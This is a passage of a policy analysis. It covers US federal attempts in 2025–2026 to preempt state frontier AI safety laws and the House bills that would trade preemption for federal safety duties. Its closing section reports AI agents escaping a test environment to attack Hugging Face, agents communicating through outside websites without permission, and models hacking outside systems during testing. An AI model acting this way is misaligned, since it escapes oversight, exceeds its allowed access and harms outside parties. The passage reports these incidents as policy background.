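In November 2025, less than two months after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump asked Congress to try again to override state AI laws. The Senate had rejected the previous attempt 99 to 1 that July. Jung quotes Trump as saying that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Over the next eight months, his administration campaigned against state AI laws through Congress, the courts, federal grants and a consumer protection agency. A developer that disliked the state laws could hope for relief from any of these without accepting federal safety duties in return.

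### The defense bill

Trump suggested either adding a federal standard to the annual defense bill or passing it separately, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led a late push to use the defense bill, with the backing of Republican leaders. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) listed Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had argued for a federal standard overriding state rules. The industry had aimed its lobbying particularly at New York and California.

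Sacks's provision would have halted state efforts to hold companies accountable for harms from AI products. Some circulating proposals would also have created "a narrow set of federal standards". If those standards bound frontier developers, the proposals were an early version of the trade that the leverage theory describes. Insurance Journal didn't describe the standards, so it is hard to tell whether anyone was offering the safety side much.

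Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted adding preemption to the defense bill. On December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that "both sides are kind of dug in". The same day, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though Republicans were still looking at other places.

The opponents mostly wanted Congress to leave state AI laws alone. In a November 26 letter to the leaders of both parties, published by Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, the signers opposed both a moratorium in the defense bill and the executive order the White House was considering. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, described a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers that opposed the moratorium. Negotiators dropped it, so the opponents got what they wanted without a federal safety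 law.

On the other side, Leading the Future, the super PAC that Leicht described, ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. That is 2 percent of the annual revenue at which the state laws begin to treat a developer as large. The campaign spending in L, the cost of fighting on, was therefore small for companies of this size, and they could afford to lose in December and try again.

### How Executive Order 14365 works

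Trump signed the order nine days after Scalise's statement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress creates one, the administration is to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

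The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Frontier laws don't tell a developer what its model should answer, so they fall outside the first category. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so it could fall into the second if the department thought those requirements violated the First Amendment.

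States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use for his moratorium. These funds are the money left after a state has paid for building networks. Agencies would also consider similar conditions on their other grants. A state that already had such a law could still qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This meant the administration could negotiate moratoriums state by state, without a vote in Congress.

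Once Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would also have 90 days to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This was the only part of the order that could have led to a federal duty resembling the state frontier laws. But the order set no minimum for the standard, and the FCC could decide not to adopt one.

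The order also directed White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws that conflict with its policy. The draft could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or the government's own use of AI, but the order made no such exception for frontier safety.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
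| Commerce list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published as of June 22 |
| Broadband funding condition | March 11, 2026 | No guidance as of September 30 |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list as of June 22 |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; still a proposal in late November |
| Recommendation for legislation | None | Published March 20 |

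### The threat to broadband money

About $21 billion, half of BEAD's budget, was at stake, partly because the administration had cut the cost of building the networks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan for the money within two months. In June, Arielle Roth, who runs the program, promised guidance during the summer. Her agency's September 3 notice covered only a new round of construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that later guidance would still have to specify which states would lose money over their AI laws. States were still waiting at the end of September, when a bipartisan group of six senators pressed for an answer (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

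The threat affected some legislatures even without a rule. Missouri lawmakers hesitated over a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by an AI model, because they feared losing $900 million, more than half of the state's allocation. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) also reported that Louisiana representatives had withdrawn or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed the bills.

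Brooke Donilon, chief of staff at the agency that runs BEAD, had tried to narrow the threat in March. She said the restriction would target only a "handful" of laws that directly affect "the development and success of AI". A frontier law fits that description better than most state AI laws. But there was no list of targeted laws for lawmakers to check a bill against, and the uncertainty may have deterred more states than a short list would have. At the April hearing, Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Lutnick whether the standard was "basically: Don't legislate". Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on best practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'* (2026).

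California lawmakers yielded to this kind of pressure when they abandoned a bill to cap broadband prices for poor households after federal officials warned that it could endanger the state's BEAD funding. But California, New York and Illinois did not back down on frontier AI. They may have expected to win in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026) reports that three senior House Democrats argued in a March letter that the funding condition was "blatantly unlawful" because Congress had already appropriated the money.

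### Utah's HB 286

The White House acted more directly in Utah. State Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state's AI policy office. If a company's chatbot had at least a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it, the company would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill resembled SB 53 with child safety added, and it did not let the state stop a model's release.

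On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast took the wording from a report by The Next Web. A House committee had supported the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate. The letter probably contributed, since it went to the majority leader, but there may have been other reasons.

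By calling the bill unfixable, the White House ruled out negotiating its terms. It could have asked Fiefia to drop the frontier duties and keep the child protection plan, since the order exempted state child safety laws from its legislative proposal. That exemption evidently didn't stop the White House from opposing a bill that covered both subjects.

The episode matters for the leverage theory because Utah is a Republican state. Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois can look like a Democratic project, but a Utah law would have given Republicans in Congress a reason to treat such rules as normal. It would also have made a fourth or fifth state law more likely, and the theory depends partly on fear of those later laws.

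On June 23, after opposing the White House, Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state senate seat against the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He was senator-elect by late November. Many issues can decide a local primary, so this isn't evidence that Utah Republicans voted for AI regulation. But a Republican legislator elsewhere could reasonably conclude that sponsoring a frontier bill need not end their career. Fiefia could also try again in the senate, where the first bill died.

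### Colorado rewrites a different kind of law

Colorado's AI Act was the only state law that Trump's order named. It covered systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The act was not a frontier law and had no provisions on catastrophic risk.

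xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the act compelled speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, used terms too vague to follow and violated equal protection. On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, using the equal protection argument. The department objected that companies had to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between men and women, while the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

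The federal government is not known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The department's argument in Colorado would be of little use against these laws, because they don't regulate discrimination and have no diversity exemption. Two of xAI's other arguments would apply more easily, because the frontier laws compel companies to publish information and cover developers that train their models in other states.

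Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department intervened. Jung wrote that the court blocked all enforcement three days later, while Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled on the suits. Both accounts can be true if the court only put into effect the pause the state had already accepted. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement focused on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

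The administration can claim some credit, but Colorado had long been retreating from its original AI act. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The legislature postponed the act in August 2025, before Trump's order, and a working group that Polis had convened proposed amendments in March 2026, before xAI sued. Federal pressure probably hurried a change that the governor already wanted. Colorado is therefore a poor guide to California, whose governor had promoted the state's frontier law as a blueprint for other states.

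### The FTC's theory of preemption

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about accuracy in AI systems. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The act does not expressly preempt state law, so the agency relied on implied preemption.

The FTC argues that a company deceives its customers if it markets a hiring tool as accurate but secretly adjusts the results, even to comply with a state discrimination law. A state can't require a company to break federal law, so in the FTC's view, federal law overrides the state law. The FTC (2026) wrote that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

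The argument is vulnerable because it depends on the word "secretly". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the target as companies that steer outputs toward undisclosed goals. A company that told customers about the adjustment would no longer be deceiving them, so it could comply with both laws. If so, little direct conflict remains for preemption to resolve.

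The other objection is that the FTC lacks the authority to do this. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone, and that it has no power to preempt state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the agency could not use Section 5 to displace state AI laws that Congress had left standing. It also argued that a federal agency would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. The objection about preemption seems right about the policy statement itself, because a policy statement only tells companies how an agency plans to enforce a statute, and any preemption has to come from the statute. The FTC could argue in a lawsuit that a state law conflicts with Section 5, but a court would decide whether it does.

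The statement also appeared almost four months after the deadline, when Colorado, its main target, had already changed its law (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Even if a court accepted the theory in full, that would not invalidate SB 53, because a developer can publish a framework and report incidents without changing any of its model's answers.

### The March framework

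On March 20, the White House published the legislative recommendation that the order had called for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress to require AI services likely to attract minors to check ages and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asked Congress to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers.

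The framework proposed no safety duties for frontier developers. Its only passage on frontier models recommended that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what these models can do, and that they make plans to deal with potential concerns. Those plans could include "consultation with frontier AI model developers", but the framework didn't ask Congress to require developers to take part. It also didn't ask Congress to require them to test models, publish safety frameworks or report incidents. It opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards.

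The framework was much more definite about state law. States could keep their powers over zoning, their own use of AI, and generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and they could not penalize a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model. The rule on development would preempt most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and the White House was not proposing a federal safety standard for frontier AI to replace them.

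The framework offered child protections in exchange for preemption. That might have won over a senator such as Blackburn, who had asked for online protections before preemption, but it offered nothing to senators worried about catastrophic risk. EPIC, whose concerns are wider than frontier safety, dismissed the framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

### How good an alternative industry had

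The campaign did not remove any state's frontier law. California's stayed in force throughout, and New York and Illinois finished theirs while the order was in effect. Jung, who wants a federal standard, pointed out that a plaintiff can challenge only one law at a time and has to show that it is unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department also relied on xAI to bring the case, and Jung expected the department to have more difficulty with suits of its own.

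The campaign was more successful against laws that states had not yet passed. Utah's bill died, and legislators in Missouri and Louisiana backed away from others. Blocking future laws can reduce the pressure on a developer even if every existing law survives. In the first example of the inequality, state laws cost the developer 100, the federal floor costs 60 and the fight costs 5, so the developer accepts the floor if p, its chance of bare preemption, is below 0.45. Suppose 60 of the 100 comes from laws that states might pass later, and White House threats halve that part. The cost of state laws then falls to 70, and the developer accepts the floor only if p is below about 0.21.

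However, the two failures in Congress should have lowered the developer's estimate of p, and the executive branch could not raise it much by itself. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time, while a state law stays in force until somebody repeals it or a court strikes it down. Companies had gained time and a reason to expect fewer new laws, which made waiting easier. But they still lacked the permanent relief they wanted from Congress, and a separate bill to provide it needed 60 votes in the Senate.

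## June and July 2026: House bills that trade preemption for federal safety duties

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4, 2026, the two released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on model development for three years and put binding safety duties on frontier developers. The leverage theory predicts roughly this trade. In July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would limit preemption to three subjects and let the federal government halt a dangerous model, which none of the state frontier laws allows.

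### Mythos and the sponsors' motives

On April 7, Anthropic told the Trump administration about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* treats this as essential to understanding why Congress needed to legislate.

The administration had tried to kill Utah's frontier bill in February. After Mythos, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and considered compulsory licensing before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Trump signed a milder executive order a few days before the House draft appeared. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The National Security Agency was to lead the program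 and test the models' offensive cyber capabilities. The White House remained skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Trahan wrote that Mythos led her to support a bill. The Republicans gave other reasons. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte spoke of promoting innovation and protecting Americans from emerging risks, and Erin Houchin of Indiana warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The sponsors' joint op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), said that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

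State laws help explain what Republicans wanted from the deal, but not why Trahan, a Democrat, agreed to negotiate. By her own account, she did so because of a new AI model. The leverage theory assumes instead that legislators who want safety duties are already willing to negotiate and are only waiting for industry to need their votes.

On June 12, too late to influence the draft, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock was unsure whether the decision was wise, but he objected that the government had improvised it under laws written for other purposes, with no due process for the company. The decision changed the argument about the draft by giving developers a reason unrelated to California or New York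 to want a federal statute. Without one, the executive branch might take their products off the market overnight.

### What the June draft required

The draft was 269 pages long and also covered school curricula, labor statistics and data center cooling. Its frontier duties applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would have required them to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. Every frontier developer would have had to publish a report with each new model.

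Most of this came from California's SB 53, including the revenue threshold and the reporting deadlines. Like SB 53, the draft defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", with the same casualty and damage thresholds. It also copied California's requirement that the framework cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. Both House bills kept this general structure. The July bill repeats another SB 53 phrase almost exactly, counting it as an incident when a model deceives its developer only if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior".

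The draft went beyond SB 53 on auditing. Every large developer would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check twice a year whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly known as the AI Safety Institute, would have licensed the IVOs. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, put CAISI's existing budget at $15 million a year, and the draft authorized $100 million. The draft also gave Commerce the power to set minimum standards for what companies publish, which California's law lacks.

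Two smaller provisions look like responses to Mythos. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have required large developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. It would also have extended to 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust risk.

The preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model and would have expired three years after enactment. It did not cover general laws, common law claims such as product liability, or laws on how people use or deploy AI. Roll Call reported that CAISI's own authorities would also have ended after three years. If Congress let both deadlines pass, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal licensing body lost its own. That made the deal less risky for safety advocates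 but worse for developers, who would have built their compliance around a federal system that might not last and could then have faced new state laws.

### "Federalized" or preempted

Readers of the draft disagreed about whether it would displace the three state frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override a group of state measures that included Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office said in its FAQ that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but "preempt" California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content.

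The distinction between federalizing and preempting state laws makes no legal difference. Roll Call noted that the bill didn't separate the two. Its section headed "Federalization of State Laws" only preempted state laws that target model development. The draft defined development to include training a model, evaluating it, and deciding before deployment whether it met the safety thresholds for release. A law that makes a company publish and follow a framework on those decisions regulates development, so the three frontier laws would have lost at least their framework duties for three years. "Federalize" seems to mean only that similar duties would reappear in federal law and that state attorneys general could enforce them.

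The Examiner's report may be right about some of the other laws it listed, such as New York's rule on AI in advertising, which concerns how people use a model. Parts of the frontier laws might also have survived. The draft exempted regulation after deployment, which could include a duty to report harm caused by a model already on sale.

### Objections to the June draft

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out. Its statement (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *STATEMENT*, 2026) said the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

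Other opponents objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the same complaint and added that the bill gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk and defended the IVO reviews, but didn't think these justified preemption. Route Fifty reported that state leaders were again worried that Congress would take away their power to legislate.

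The sponsors could answer that they had left deployment to the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) disputes that deployment can be kept separate from development, because the core safety work on a model happens during development. Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The law applies to a product already in use, but a company may be able to comply only by retraining the model, and a court could then decide that the state was regulating development.

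One of the draft's provisions for workers would have required employers to disclose in layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor. The presidents of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, still gave the bill a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

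The draft drew objections from the right. Rep. Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", while Republicans who shared the White House's aims thought the draft preempted too little. In March the administration had asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, with no new duties on frontier developers in exchange. The draft barred states for three years and made audits compulsory. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but also criticized its "aggressive auditing regime" and feared for companies' trade secrets.

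ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the House. That seemed reasonable because its opponents included some members of both parties, some of the industry that wanted preemption, and most of the groups that wanted safety rules.

### Bullock's case for one-to-one preemption

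Bullock thought both the draft and some of its critics were mistaken. He considered its safety provisions the best federal framework yet proposed, but he would have voted against the draft as written because of its preemption clause. He explained how much he thought each side of the trade was worth.

He first argues that AI may have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, possibly within two. If it does, he says, only the federal government will have the money, expertise and constitutional authority to regulate it. It can't build that expertise in a few months, so he thinks it should begin now, even if its first rules add little to state laws.

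Auditing is Bullock's main example. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards and show competence, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define either. AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on customers, with only the distant prospect of a lawsuit to restrain them. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licenses, and write rules on conflicts of interest. He doesn't blame Illinois for lacking such a program, since he thinks no state could run one for software companies based elsewhere.

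He also found weaknesses in the federal duties. The whistleblower section protected only people who reported a violation of federal AI law, though a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. If an IVO found a company's safety measures inadequate, the draft didn't clearly require the company to fix them. The program also depended on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thought the statute might be worth having even if the department ran the program badly at first. Later events could increase political pressure for oversight, and further evidence of danger might make the Trump administration more willing to use its new powers.

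His objection to the preemption clause is about the words "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption statute uses. He compares them with two existing phrases. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI development would cover almost anything connected with it. The federal law on spam email is narrower and overrides only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. He expects courts to read the draft's wording as falling between these two in breadth, and to ask what a state law does in practice.

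In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court similarly struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not stand or walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban was in effect such a rule. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training by rewriting it as a rule about selling chatbots.

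On this reading, the clause would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as the milder law Colorado passed in May. It might also have displaced chatbot laws such as Idaho's. Bullock worried even more about laws states hadn't written yet. He expected models to become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, and states to respond with rules that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Preemption would block those rules, and Congress might leave the 2026 framework unchanged for years because it rarely passes such laws.

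He proposes that the federal law displace state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, because it would do those jobs better, and leave all other state laws in place. He also thinks this is better politics, because child safety groups have a lot of influence and a frontier safety bill gains nothing by threatening their laws. He tells critics who would rather have no bill that the alternative is more decisions like the one on Fable 5.

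I find his point about future laws harder to reconcile with one-to-one preemption than he suggests.

If a state passed a much stricter audit law in 2028, it would be void because Congress would have already taken over that subject. Federal rulemaking could make up for this, but only if officials were willing to use it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill dropped the education, workforce and cybersecurity titles and kept the frontier rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace CAISI with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the IVOs.

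It sorts frontier developers into three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. It must publish a report on each new model and report incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It must add a framework, an annual compliance audit and an annual registration.
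- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire an IVO.

These tests cover different companies than SB 53 does. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would count as large under the federal bill but not under California's law. A lab that had spent billions and sold nothing would fall outside both upper tiers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

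The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which addresses the problem of companies that publish almost nothing. The bill is also stricter than SB 53 on incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report incidents. The bill is looser than the June draft in one respect, because its list of framework topics has no separate entry for the risk from models a company uses internally, although large developers would still send the Under Secretary summaries of that risk every three months.

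#### How an IVO review would work

An organization applying for a license would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. Once hired, it would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any problems, and the organization would have a further seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Under Secretary would receive all of this, and the public would receive a redacted version of the report.

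The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Under the bill, each IVO would propose a method and the Under Secretary would decide whether it is adequate.

An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict that Illinois's auditors lack. In exchange, the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where willful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

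The bill only partly fixes the enforcement gap that Bullock found in the June draft. A developer can be fined for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding records or failing to respond to a report, but no provision directly fines it for responding that it will take no corrective action. The Under Secretary might close the gap by regulation, since the licensing rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, the main remedy applies only when an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

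#### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and justify the order with evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

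This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would give developers some protection against another Fable 5 decision, though how much is uncertain, because the government could argue that it was acting on other grounds, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

A Republican who had supported the moratorium introduced a bill with a power to stop a company's training run. The leverage theory doesn't easily explain this, because pressure from state laws that developers can easily tolerate should produce a federal law that requires little more than those laws do. Mythos and the Fable 5 order are more likely causes than anything a state had enacted.

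#### Penalties and state attorneys general

Breaches of the publication, reporting and IVO rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a new violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law, but they could not sue to enforce an emergency order. A suit by the U.S. attorney general would block or pause state suits over the same violations, and a state could resume its case only if the federal one was dismissed without a binding result.

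### Section 9 and the word "new"

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The clause covers far fewer state laws than the June draft but, unlike that draft, has no expiry date.

The bill doesn't define "new", and whether existing state laws survive depends on what it means. If it means obligations created after the federal act, SB 53 survives, but California can't strengthen it. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, the parts of SB 53 that differ from federal law are void. The word's ordinary meaning supports the first reading, which favors the states. The bill also bans enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them. This somewhat supports the second reading, which favors industry, because a ban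 on enforcement would be less necessary if the clause covered only future laws.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors probably meant to displace all three. But the office's summary is not legally binding, and the bill's text does not clearly displace them. The New York and Illinois laws would pose an extra problem because their main duties had been enacted but were not yet in force. A court would have to decide whether an audit duty passed in 2026 and starting in 2028 was new in 2027.

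If the clause does displace existing laws, it would leave a gap, because Section 9 has no delayed start and developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Congress had enacted the bill on January 1, 2027, California could have lost its framework rule that day, and developers would not have had to publish federal frameworks until 2028.

The bill's preemption also doesn't match its duties exactly. Section 9 protects every AI developer, including companies too small for the federal framework and audit rules, so states could not apply their own rules on the three preempted subjects to those companies. Some state powers fall outside those subjects. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, which matters because the bill has none of its own. A flat ban on releasing a model that its developer considers unreasonably dangerous, like the one New York dropped,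 might also survive, although a court could find that it conflicted with the federal emergency powers. If such a ban survived, the bill would free developers from the state rules they find easiest to live with but leave them exposed to one of those they fear most.

### The duties compared

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | California: SB 53 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for framework duty | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same as California |
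| Minimum standard for frameworks | Commerce may set one | Under Secretary must set one | None | None |
| Compliance audit | Twice a year, by an IVO | Every year | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Review of whether safety measures are adequate | Twice a year, all large developers | At least every six months, very large developers only | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger |
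| Whistleblower protection | For reports of federal AI violations | None | Yes | Yes |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Effect on state law | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Bars "new" obligations in three subjects, with no expiry | Not applicable | Not applicable |

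Both federal bills would require more of the largest developers than either state does, mainly because of the IVO reviews. The July bill partly addressed industry's complaint about audits by limiting those reviews to fewer companies, and partly addressed the safety groups' objections by narrowing preemption. It also removed the June draft's whistleblower section, even though Bullock had reported that Trahan's office was open to strengthening that section.

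### Who supported the bills

The sponsors' June announcement named three House Republicans (Obernolte, Houchin and Scott Franklin of Florida) and three House Democrats (Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California) as backers of the draft. It listed no companies. Peters called the draft only "an encouraging first step". Steidler, writing for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, called it perhaps the most important thing Congress had ever done on AI. NetChoice backed the general effort but not the audits. The Alliance for Secure AI did back the audits, though not the preemption.

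Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticized the earlier draft and run advertisements in June against Trahan's involvement, judged the FRONTIER Act an improvement that still needed critical changes. Seven weeks after Carson called preemption a generational mistake, the group had moved from opposing the trade to arguing about its terms.

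## August to December 2026: calls for federal rules, the midterm elections and a rewritten bill

In July 2026, the month Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. The attack gave Rep. Houchin, who had warned in June of fifty different state laws, another reason for the bill. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking outside systems during testing. By then, Reuters had also found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, according to The Business Times'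 *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These incidents changed what OpenAI said it wanted from Congress.

### What OpenAI asked for

On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI, which eighteen months earlier had offered the White House a "purely voluntary" partnership, now wanted Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. It also wanted shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successive generations of more capable AI by themselves.

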